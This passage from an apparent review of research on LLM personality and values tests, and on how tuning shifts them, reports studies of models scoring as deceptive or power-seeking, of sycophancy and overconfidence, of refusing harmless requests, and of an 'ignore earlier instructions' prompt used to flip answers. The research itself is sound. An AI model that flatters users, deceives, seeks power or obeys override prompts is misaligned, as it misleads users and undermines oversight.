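If an instruction to look good adds the same amount to both statements in a pair, the difference between them doesn't change. It also wouldn't change if all five traits really improved equally. Someone who became kinder, calmer, more organised, more sociable and more curious to the same degree would answer these pairs much as before. The method can therefore show that a shift is general, but not whether it is a real change in the traits or only an effort to look good.

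The experiment also shows that the models can express five distinct traits when a prompt describes them. The models can therefore probably tell the traits apart, even though Zierahn and colleagues found that the traits merge in answers given without such a description.

Okada and colleagues tested only tuned models, and the shift they measured came from an explicit instruction. A useful next step would be to give the same pairs of statements to a base model and its tuned version. If the usual difference between the two disappeared, tuning would mainly have added a general preference for desirable statements. If the tuned model still chose, say, agreeable statements over equally desirable conscientious ones more often than the base model did, tuning would have changed specific traits too.

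Language models may already have a single evaluative dimension before tuning. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) used language models to analyse three sets of trait words from classic studies of personality vocabulary. The words formed one general factor, which ran from undesirable to desirable traits and correlated at 0.86 with a general factor from the original research. A model that predicts text well has to represent this pattern, since writers who call someone "kind" are more likely to add "reliable" than "cruel". Tuning may then only have to move the model's self-description towards the desirable end of this dimension. That would be a much smaller change than building five traits, and would explain why so many models end up with a similar profile.

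Some evidence suggests that a single tendency doesn't explain all of tuned models' answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found five factors in their answers to items written for language models. One, Responsiveness, is a broad "good assistant" factor that combines items from 11 of the 12 dimensions the researchers started with. But another, Guardedness, was almost independent of the other factors, with correlations of 0.09 or less. None of the five correlated significantly with a Big Five trait after correction for multiple tests, though with 25 models even a correlation as high as 0.53 could fall short of significance. Tuned models may therefore differ in ways that a Big Five questionnaire doesn't measure, even if their Big Five scores mostly reflect one dimension.

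In Meyer and colleagues' equations, a tendency to look good counts as part of the trait and not as response bias, because it leads to high ratings on "is kind" and low ratings on "is cold". The bias that accounts for most of the differences between their models is towards agreement in some models and towards disagreement in others. Social desirability can't explain that bias, although most tuned models could still share a tendency to look good.

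### The midpoint problem

A respondent who chooses all five ratings equally often scores 3 on every trait. This makes it harder to claim that tuning shifts a model's personality, because the base model may have had no profile to shift.

Suppose a share w of a model's answers depends on the content of the items and the rest are random. If the content-based answers alone would give a score of t, the expected score is

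score = 3 + w(t − 3)

Suppose the share of answers that depend on content (w) is 0.1 for a base model and 0.9 for a tuned model, and those answers average 4.2 on agreeableness (t) for both. If the remaining answers average 3, the base model scores 3.12 and the tuned model 4.08. The tuned model scores higher because more of its answers depend on content, even though those answers are no more agreeable than the base model's.

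A second base model might have w = 1 and t = 3.12, so all its answers depend on the items and describe someone of average agreeableness. It also scores 3.12. For this model, an increase to 4.08 after tuning would be a real change in the self-description. We can't tell the two cases apart from the average scores.

The answers to individual items can distinguish the two cases. In the first case, the ratings have little to do with what the items say, so positively keyed and reverse-keyed items get nearly the same average rating. The answers are also spread almost evenly across the options after the researcher averages over the orders of the options. In the second case, the model may give a neutral rating with high confidence, or agree clearly with some agreeable statements and disagree clearly with others.

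The first case is often close to the truth for older base models, such as Llama 2. But the Qwen and Gemma models from 2024 and 2025 already responded to the content of values items before tuning, so a Big Five score near 3 could hide a weak profile.

Han and colleagues' regression can't show whether tuning changes a profile. Standardising a score subtracts the average of all the models, so a coefficient doesn't show how far either group was from the midpoint of 3. To show that tuning changes a profile, a study would have to report the base model's adjusted scores with their uncertainty, and estimate how many of its answers depend on the content of the items. If a model scored reliably below 3 on agreeableness before tuning and above 3 afterwards, that would be strong evidence, because removing noise can move a score away from 3 but not across it.

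Tuned models can also score close to 3, for other reasons. GPT-4's score of exactly 3.00 on extraversion with single items may come from repeated neutral answers or from strong answers that cancel out. An assistant that chooses the middle option because the item doesn't apply to software gets the same average as one that answers at random.

### Dark traits in base models

The midpoint problem is more misleading on dark-triad tests because the desirable score is at the bottom of the scale. A respondent who answers at random gets an average psychopathy score of 3, which seems alarmingly high compared with the score of someone who rejects callous statements. Tuning that only made a model's answers depend on the content of the statements would therefore look like a moral improvement.

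TRAIT, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures personality through responses to situations rather than self-description. Its 8,000 multiple-choice questions cover the Big Five and the dark triad. Each question describes a situation and offers four responses, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. In one psychopathy question, a person asks if it is okay to destroy a rival's business in revenge. The high options are to hack the rival's computer system or spread rumours, and the low options are to talk to the rival or improve one's own business. The score is the percentage of questions for which the model picks a high option, so random answers give 50%.

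Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used TRAIT to test whether the text about AI in a base model's training data affects its answers. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The main versions differed only in their material on AI:

- The unfiltered model had the usual amount of text about AI.
- The filtered model had most of that text removed.
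- Two other models had the usual text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the data. In one model, these described AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and in the other, AI systems that choose not to.

The researchers told the model in each prompt that it was an AI system, and they counted the most probable letter as its answer. The results therefore show the model's prediction of how an AI would respond, which may differ from how the model would continue a story about a person.

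The model trained with documents on well-behaved AI systems scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered model and the model trained with documents on badly behaved AI systems. The filtered model scored higher on the dark traits than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system behaves, so its answers were closer to chance; they don't interpret the higher scores as a darker personality. This is another form of the midpoint problem, since a well-behaved respondent scores near zero and both random and malicious answers raise the score.

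The models differed very little on the Big Five, although the documents on well-behaved AI reduced the share of harmful choices in a separate set of AI scenarios from 45% to 9%. If the documents had moved the models along a single dimension from bad to good, the Big Five scores should have changed too. The dark-triad questions may be closer in subject to the documents, which were about deception and power, and Tice and colleagues consider the effect on general personality fairly narrow. Still, the result shows that a model can improve on dark traits without gaining a more desirable Big Five profile.

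The paper is inconsistent about which model had the lowest dark-triad scores. A figure caption names a filtered model with documents on badly behaved AI, but the paper's lists of trained models include no such version. The intended model is probably the filtered one with documents on well-behaved AI.

#### Control of option order

The descriptions of the test format also disagree. According to the main text, the researchers used the same eight formats as for the AI scenarios, which combine four wordings with two option orders. The appendix mentions six wordings but doesn't mention order, while the captions refer to eight variations. The researchers therefore seem to have controlled for order, but this isn't certain.

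Reversing the order of four options only partly controls for a model's preference for certain letters. In the revenge question, the high options are B and D, and reversing the list moves them to C and A. Each letter then stands for a high option once and a low option once, so a model that always picks A scores exactly 50%. If the high options were A and D, they would still be A and D after the reversal, and the same model would pick a high option both times. Over 8,000 questions, such cases should largely cancel out if the options are in random positions. The remaining bias pulls scores towards 50%, which makes a model look darker than its content-based answers would.

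The unfiltered model had the strongest order bias of the models compared on the AI scenarios. If it had the same bias on TRAIT, that could explain part of the gap between it and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The effect probably isn't large, because the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time on most of the scenario prompts. The models were also better prepared for multiple-choice tests than most base models, since their training data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions.

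#### Dark traits after post-training

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all the models in the same way, using about two million example conversations followed by preference optimisation. Dark-triad scores generally fell below those of the base models, and most of the differences between versions disappeared. A system prompt describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant lowered all three scores further. The unfiltered model and the one trained with documents about badly behaved AI still seemed to have higher psychopathy scores, but the researchers call this result inconclusive, and psychopathy was the trait most sensitive to the prompt.

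These pairs are unusually well matched because the researchers controlled all the training data. But the prompts changed between the two tests. The tuned models were also trained on multiple-choice questions in the chat format, so part of the drop in dark-triad scores could come from fewer random answers.

Another reason for caution is that the post-training data included more than 100,000 safety examples, many of them about handling harmful requests. A question about hacking a rival's business closely resembles such a request. A model that has learned to refuse these requests will get a low psychopathy score whether or not its responses have become less callous in other ways.

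## Values questionnaires before and after tuning

Trait questionnaires measure what respondents are usually like, while values questionnaires measure what matters to them, so an untidy person can still value order. Coherent answers to a values questionnaire should also trade off against each other, because a person who puts wealth and status first will often have to give up some concern for equality. Traits don't have to trade off in this way, since someone can be kind, calm, organised, sociable and curious all at once.

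### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict, an idea that *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes as a common basis for research on values. The ten values form four groups:

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
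| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement |

Hedonism, the tenth value, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) with 40 portraits for the ten values. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) describes a revised version with 57 items that divides the circle into 19 narrower values. Two sample items in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) describe a woman who wants a lot of money and expensive things (power) and a woman who believes everyone should have equal opportunities (universalism). A respondent can answer "very much like me" to both, but across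 many people, those who identify most with the first should identify less with the second.

The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, so a model that answers 5 to everything appears to care strongly about all ten values. Researchers can correct for this with a step that *GYROval* (2026) calls Schwartz ipsative centring:

centred score = average rating on the value's items − average rating on all items

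If a model adds the same amount to every rating, the two averages rise equally and the centred score doesn't change. The model that always answers 5 therefore scores 0 on every value, although the same answers on the Big Five Inventory produce what looks like a personality.

Centring creates some trade-offs between values by arithmetic alone. If ten equally variable scores were independent before centring, each pair would correlate at −1/9 afterwards, or about −0.11. To show that a model's answers follow the circle, researchers need to find that opposite values correlate much more negatively than this and that neighbouring values correlate positively. Centring also leaves the midpoint problem unsolved, because a model that answers at random has an expected centred score of 0 on every value.

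Tuned models can reproduce part of the circle when a prompt describes a person. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, seven tuned models answered the PVQ as a right-wing person. On average, their centred scores rose by 2.13 points for power and 1.55 for security, and fell by 2.47 for universalism and 1.53 for benevolence. Power and universalism belong to opposite groups, so the circle predicts their opposite movement. Right-wing respondents in the human sample also scored higher on power and lower on universalism, but not higher on security, so the models may have drawn partly on a stereotype.

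### Matched pairs on values

In the same study's four matched pairs, tuning made the ratings on the original PVQ items depend more on which value an item described. That comparison doesn't show which values become more important after tuning.

To study the direction of change, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave 106 models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. They converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They sent each model 150,000 queries and used about 95,000 people as the comparison group. In three matched pairs (BLOOM 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), tuning narrowed the spread of the scores and shifted their centre.

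The direction of movement depended on the model family. Tuning moved Qwen models almost straight towards the human average. It moved earlier Llama models in a considerably different direction, although the difference was smaller for Llama 3.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to each developer's training data and objectives.

They call the process "value crystallization" and conclude that language models have a stable core of values. The narrower spread is weak evidence for this, because a sharper answer distribution narrows the spread even if the model still favours the same answers. The shift in the centre is also ambiguous if the base model answered partly at random, because any move away from random answers shifts the centre.

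Zhang and colleagues also claim that advanced models have the most concentrated values, but their figures don't clearly support this. The closed models are less concentrated on average, with a dispersion of 0.159 compared with 0.110 for the smaller open models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 have the highest dispersions in the table, at 0.45 and 0.48.

### Why base models can look more consistent

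Han and colleagues found that tuning made most personality scores steadier. But Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* that the base models generally answered questions about values more consistently than their tuned versions did.

Moore and colleagues' dataset has about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including euthanasia and women's rights. GPT-4 wrote the questions, their paraphrases and their translations. Two of the researchers read every question in English, and the team reviewed all the English paraphrases. They compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 34B. For each question, they shuffled the order of the answers, read the probability the model gave each answer letter, and classified each answer as supporting or opposing the topic.

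The paper measures how much answers changed between paraphrases of one question, and between different questions on one topic. On the topic measure, where 0 means identical answers and 0.46 is the maximum, Llama 3 averaged 0.12 before tuning and 0.19 after. Across topics, the base model's scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 and the tuned model's from 0 to 0.45. The tuned versions of Llama 2 and Yi were also less consistent than their base models on paraphrases. The paper contradicts itself about Llama 3 on this measure. In the text, the tuned model is 33% less consistent on paraphrases, but in a figure caption it is the exception to the pattern.

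The measure comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two answer distributions P and Q with their average M:

divergence = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)]/2

Here H is the entropy of a distribution, this time not normalised. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that don't overlap. Moore and colleagues find a central distribution for all the answers on a topic and average each answer's distance from it. Their formula doesn't include a square root, but the maximum of 0.46 fits only if the distance is the square root of the divergence, calculated with natural logarithms. The last column below uses this version.

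| Support/opposition on two questions | Divergence, in bits | Score on Moore and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|
| 52/48, then 48/52 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 60/40, then 40/60 | 0.029 | 0.07 |
| 67/33, then 33/67 | 0.085 | 0.12 |
| 95/5, then 70/30 | 0.085 | 0.12 |
| 100/0, then 0/100 | 1 | 0.46 |

A model whose split between support and opposition goes from 52/48 to 48/52 has changed its preferred answer but scores as almost perfectly consistent, because the split was nearly even both times. A shift from 95/5 to 70/30 scores as much less consistent, although the model supports the topic both times, and gets the same score as a shift from two-to-one support to two-to-one opposition.

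This was partly deliberate. Moore and colleagues used probabilities to distinguish a model that always gives both answers equal weight from one that alternates between being certain of each. That is reasonable for measuring changes in probability, but a model can then count as consistent without holding any particular value.

Mild hedging could explain why the base models came out ahead. If Llama 3's base model usually gave answers between 60/40 and 77/23, sometimes in favour and sometimes against, its topic scores would fall roughly between 0.07 and 0.20. Extreme hedging doesn't fit, because a model that always stayed within two points of an even split would score about 0.01, far below the base model's lowest topic score of 0.07. A tuned model can reach 0.45 only by answering with near certainty on both sides.

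The published results don't include the base models' answer distributions, so hedging is a plausible explanation but not an established one. A base model with strong preferences that varied moderately between questions could get the same scores. Two other findings make hedging more likely. Base models spread their adjusted answers almost evenly on the census questions, with a normalised entropy close to 1. Moore and colleagues also warn that they probably overestimated human inconsistency, because people could answer only yes or no, even when their preference was slight. The same warning applies to tuned models if their probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

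The topics also contribute to the gap. The questions on euthanasia ask whether it should be legal and whether legalisation could lead to misuse. Someone can sensibly answer yes to both, but the first answer counts as support and the second as opposition. Sensible answers to the questions on women's rights, such as whether women should receive equal pay for equal work, mostly fall on the same side. Llama 3's tuned version scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, while the base model scored about 0.2 and 0.1. People's scores also varied by topic, from 0 to 0.44. Some of the tuned model's inconsistency may therefore reflect the content of the questions.

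Researchers could settle this by counting how often each model's preferred answer changes and reporting the average entropy alongside that count. The temperature test suggested for personality scores would also help. If the base model lost its advantage once its answers were as certain as the tuned model's, hedging would be the main explanation.

Moore and colleagues also gave models a short, 21-item version of the PVQ with instructions such as "answer according to the value of self-direction", to test whether naming a value would shift the answers to its items. Naming an unrelated value tended to shift those answers more than naming the relevant one. The models may need a fuller description, such as a political persona, before their answers move around the circle in a recognisable way.

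### Political tests

An earlier study, Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), compared base and conversational models on political orientation tests. The conversational models tended to score left of centre, while the base models scored close to the centre on average. This suggested that tuning might create the political preference, but Rozado considered the base models' results inconclusive.

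His later study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), shows why that caution was justified. Three political tests again placed the base models near the centre, but three other methods found a very mild lean to the left. Rozado suggests that the base models' often incoherent answers added noise to the tests. This is another example of the midpoint problem, where a base model can look neutral when it has a weak preference.

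The study also includes two models that Rozado had tuned towards particular politics, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, and both scored on their intended side. Tuning can therefore move political answers in either direction, and the leftward lean of most assistants must come from something more specific than learning to follow instructions.

### How supervised fine-tuning sets a stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saving copies during training to track how their replies changed. Each copy wrote five replies to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then judged how far each reply supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. In a manual check of 100 replies, the researchers agreed with 92% of its judgements.

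The models started with supervised fine-tuning on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks and answers. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral reply by only 0.01, but that of a supportive reply by 0.15.

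The tuning data explain much of the difference. In a sample of each dataset's answers on these topics, the researchers classified 72% of WildChat's as neutral and 67% of Alpaca's as supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so a model can pick up a stance from data that nobody chose for the values they express.

The researchers then applied three preference optimisation methods. PPO trains the model to get high scores from a separate reward model. DPO uses pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Both discourage the model from moving too far from its starting point. SimPO also uses pairs but has no such restraint.

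Bhatia and colleagues report "minimal to no value drift" with two standard datasets, but their figures don't support that description for every topic. On climate change, SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. On abortion, support changed less, by between 0.05 and 0.11. Supervised fine-tuning may still have the larger effect overall.

The researchers suspected that standard preference data have little effect because the preferred and rejected answers usually take a similar stance and differ mainly in style. They tested this with 9,453 prompts, each paired with one answer in favour of a position and one against. PPO still hardly changed Llama 3 3B's stance on immigration. DPO changed it far more, by a reported 0.53 when the preferred answers supported immigration, but only partly reversed it when the preferred answers opposed immigration.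 SimPO raised support by 0.15. Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's opinions, but the result depends on the method, the contrast between the answers and the model's existing stance.

### Which training stage can reverse a preference

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions in the training data much more closely. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. Other pairs of groups differed in education or religion. For each pair, they made 11 datasets in which the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps.

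The researchers trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B in five ways. All began with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers from the model and reinforces the ones that receive higher rewards.

The main measure is an agreement score, which counts only answers that match one of the two groups' majorities:

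agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

On questions covered by the training data, every path amplified the imbalance in the data. For example, if 70% of the examples took the Democratic side, more than 70% of the model's answers did too. The amplification remained when the researchers used the full answer distributions, so it was not caused only by choosing the most probable answer, which can let a small majority in the data decide every answer. It was weakest on the two paths that ended with GRPO, and much weaker when the model reasoned before answering.

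To find out which stage could undo a preference, Liu and colleagues first made 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose Democratic agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. In the final stage, they trained each version separately on each of the 11 mixtures, giving 121 combinations for each path.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning could overturn any starting preference. Regardless of that preference, the models reached an even balance when between 40% and 60% of the answers in the final data were Democratic. DPO preserved more of the earlier preference. Balanced data changed it little, and reversing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing examples. With GRPO, some models did not reach an even balance with any mixture of data. Training sequences that combined DPO and GRPO removed preferences least effectively.

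A model can also retain a trace of its earlier training after its answers have changed. Liu and colleagues tried to push models towards the opposing group's answers in two ways. One was a prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposing answer. The other was to scale back the changes that the final training stage had made to the model's weights. They measured the flip rate, the share of the favoured group's answers that switched to the opposing group's. The table shows the average flip rates for two-stage versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

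| Preference after the first stage | Preference after the final stage | Flip rate with the prompt | Flip rate after scaling back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Neutral | Democratic | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Neutral | Republican | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Republican | Republican | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Democratic | Democratic | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Republican | Democratic | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Democratic | Republican | 0.06 | 0.48 |

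The prompt had the most effect on models that were neutral after both stages, and generally little effect on those with a clear preference after the first stage. Scaling back the final stage had a large effect only when that stage had reversed the earlier preference. This is partly to be expected, because removing some of the final training brings back what came before, but it does show that the earlier preference was still recoverable from the weights.

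Preferences also spread between models. Liu and colleagues had versions of Llama with opposite preferences answer mathematics, commonsense and general knowledge questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination, the smaller models' preferences diverged in the same direction as their teachers', although the training questions weren't about opinions.

Liu and colleagues didn't score the base models before training, so their experiment doesn't show how tuning changed them. Ordinary post-training data also contain far fewer explicit opinion questions than their data. The results show what each kind of training can do, but Bhatia and colleagues' experiments with public datasets are closer to how developers normally train assistants.

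### Whether values follow the Big Five pattern

Values questionnaires resemble Big Five questionnaires in how clearly models answer them. Tuning makes answers to the original PVQ items depend more on the items' content, and it narrowed the spread of value scores in Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs. Base models often score near the middle of a test's range, where a weak preference is hard to distinguish from random answers. Moore and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because their measure gives good scores to models with little or no preference.

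Values and personality questionnaires are less alike in the direction of change. Each Big Five trait has a socially desirable end, so a model can give more desirable answers on all five at once. Centred value scores can't all rise together, and people disagree about whether security should come before freedom or tradition before novelty. A tendency to give socially desirable answers therefore doesn't determine a single values profile. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, tuning the same base model on two ordinary datasets moved it towards neutrality with one and towards support with the other.

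Some values may still have a common direction, since concern for others generally sounds better than a desire for power. The leftward lean in Rozado's tests also suggests that many assistants end up with similar opinions. But in Zhang and colleagues' results, stimulation, a taste for novelty and excitement, ranks first for 9 of the 12 closed models, ahead of benevolence and universalism. That is not the most obvious value for a model tuned to appear helpful and safe. The researchers' method of converting survey answers into values may have contributed to this ranking.

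The evidence therefore supports a common change in how definite the answers are after tuning, but not a common values profile. A stronger test would compare centred PVQ scores for many matched pairs of base and tuned models, with the answer scale presented in both directions. If tuning raised benevolence and universalism relative to power and achievement across developers, its effect on values would be more like its effect on the Big Five than the current results suggest.

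## Whether the self-description predicts behaviour

A model's character should show in its behaviour as well as in its self-description. Post-training could make a model describe itself in a consistent and flattering way without changing how it acts. To test this, researchers give a model a questionnaire that measures a trait and a task in which that trait should affect behaviour, then check whether the two results correlate.

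Researchers can test whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour in two ways. They can compare different models, as studies of people compare individuals, to see whether those with high scores on a trait act differently from those with low scores. They can also compare repeated runs of one model, to see whether it acts more agreeably in the runs where it rates itself as more agreeable. A model whose scores never change can fail this second test even if its self-description is accurate, because a constant score can't correlate with anything.

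### Personality scores and behaviour across repeated runs

Han and colleagues used the second approach with the six tuned models from their matched pairs and six larger tuned models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. They adapted tasks from psychology to get five measures of behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the model does | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over; good cards earn points, a bad card costs points and ends the game | Number of cards |
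| Social bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups | Strength of the stereotype |
| Honesty about knowledge | Answers a factual question and rates its confidence from 0 to 10 | Overconfidence |
| Honesty on reflection | Rates its confidence in the same answer again | Change in confidence |
| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma with yes or no, then again after the user favours the opposite answer | How often it switches |

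Each model completed the tasks under the same 27 combinations of settings as the questionnaires, but in separate conversations. The five measures and six traits (the Big Five and self-regulation) make 30 pairs. Research on people suggests the direction of the relationship for 28 of them, such as more risk-taking with higher extraversion.

About 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance at the usual threshold. The self-reports and the behaviour therefore varied together fairly often, but only 52% of the significant associations went in the direction found in people, where guessing would give 50%.

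Across all associations, significant or not, the smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the direction seen in humans 43–50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it 64% of the time, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3-235B 82%, and only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance.

Its 82% corresponds to 23 of the 28 pairs, but a single tendency could produce nearly the same result without several working traits. Suppose that in the runs where a model gave more flattering answers on all six scales, it was also less biased, less overconfident and more consistent. This alone would match the human direction in 16 of the 18 pairs for those three measures. Risk-taking and sycophancy could each add three more, for a total of 22, or 79%. This calculation assumes a separate test for each trait, as one of the paper's captions describes. Such a result would still link self-report to behaviour, but it would not be evidence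 of five distinct traits.

### Telling a model to be agreeable

Han and colleagues also gave the models personas, with instructions such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They then used logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether it had received the instruction. The coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness (p < 0.001) and 0.03 for sycophancy (p = 0.67). A score one standard deviation higher therefore multiplied the odds that the model had been given the persona by about 52 for agreeableness and 1.03 for sycophancy.

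The sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across three wordings of the instruction, and at least one of the coefficients was highly significant. Some wordings may therefore have changed the behaviour a little, though far less than the self-report changed.

The comparison also favours the self-report. The questionnaire items describe kindness and cooperation in much the same words as the instruction, so a model can score highly by repeating the instruction. The instruction is less directly related to changing a moral judgement when a user disagrees, since a compassionate person can have firm moral views.

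A second persona, described as disciplined and focused, raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking. The task may be the reason, because the prompt includes an instruction to maximise points. With 31 good cards worth 10 points each and one bad card that costs 250, for example, the expected total is highest at six or seven cards. A disciplined character and an impulsive one should both choose that number if they can work it out.

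A different test of personas had a similar outcome. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, the seven tuned models that answered as a right-wing person also answered as left-wing people and as people of a particular age, sex or level of education. The researchers compared the resulting shifts in ten values with real differences between groups in a European survey. On the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, the average cosine similarity was 0.60, where 1 means the same pattern of shifts and 0 means no relation. When they instead used the probabilities the models assigned to various replies to everyday requests, the average was −0.03.

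Changing a model's internal activity may change its behaviour more reliably. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, to find a feature for each Big Five trait in one tuned model with 8 billion parameters. The conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of 500 descriptions of conscientious reactions and in 31 of 500 descriptions of careless reactions to the same situations. Strengthening or weakening the trait features changed the advice the model gave in situations from TRAIT and its behaviour in a separate set of social tasks. The model therefore contains something trait-like that affects what it does, but this does not establish whether its ordinary questionnaire answers depend on the same features.

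### Asking about the behaviour itself

Broad traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The weak results could therefore come from the questionnaire rather than the models. Han's team tested this in a June 2026 study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*.

One study compared the Big Five with items based on the theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, what they think others expect, and how much control they feel they have. Each item names a specific action and setting, such as intending to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

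The study covers 11 tuned models and four tasks similar to the earlier ones. For each task, each item described one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The researchers ran the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, or in separate ones. They never told the model to be consistent. The table gives the average correlation across repeated runs of a model. The figures are for the intention items, except in the honesty task, where they are for attitude. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one setting matched its behaviour in the other.

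| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation over all the tasks was 0.25, or 0.40 without social bias, which is in the usual human range. The Big Five correlations were much lower under the same conditions, at most 0.07 on the first three tasks. Only 3 of 88 combinations of model, task and trait were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Each combination had about 54 observations, enough to detect a true correlation of 0.20 roughly 30% of the time. If the models had matched that correlation, which is the best that broad traits usually achieve in people, about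 26 of the 88 combinations should have been significant. This supports the earlier conclusion about the Big Five, and suggests that even the first study's figure of 24% significant associations may be unreliable.

The results for specific intentions limit that conclusion, but a correlation within one conversation is weak evidence of a disposition. A model that has just rated a policy of deferring to others can treat the policy as a cue for what to do next. The sycophancy results fit this explanation. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in the two settings (correlation 0.59), but their behaviour changed completely when the questionnaire was no longer in the context.

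Honesty is the best candidate for a real link between self-description and behaviour, since most of the correlation remained in separate conversations. The researchers call this result provisional because the two honesty policies were not true opposites, which ruled out one of their checks. Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3-235B, the exception in the first study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

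The researchers expected the negative correlation for social bias and counted it as agreement with the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But the correlation may come partly from the scoring, which reverses the sign of the behaviour score for one of the two policies. Suppose a model has a bias score of 0.5 in every run, endorses sorting the words without bias and rejects sorting them by intuition. After the reversal, its high ratings are paired with −0.5 and its low ratings with 0.5, which gives a correlation of −1 even though its behaviour never changed. Unless the scores are centred first, the reversal can also produce the near-perfect 0.98 in the last column. The researchers report that the result holds in a check based on the contrast between the policies, so the scoring may not be the whole explanation. Under either explanation, a model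 that says it intends to be unbiased may still show bias.

Personas didn't restore the link between self-description and behaviour. The researchers gave each model 30 detailed descriptions of people, which made its self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But none of the nine models that lacked a clear link in separate conversations gained one, and the link weakened in the two that had one. This fits the first study's finding that a persona changes the self-description more than the behaviour.

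### A questionnaire written for language models

Another possible reason that Big Five scores predict behaviour poorly is that human traits don't describe how language models differ. A second study from June 2026, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tests this with items about visible chatbot behaviours, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. It also compares models with each other.

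Each of the 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. The five resulting scales were responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and strong opinions) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and extra offers). To measure behaviour, each model replied five times to each of 20 ordinary user requests, which gave 2,500 replies. A sample of 300 replies was rated by 151 people, and three language-model judges rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

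| Scale | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and AI judges | People's ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
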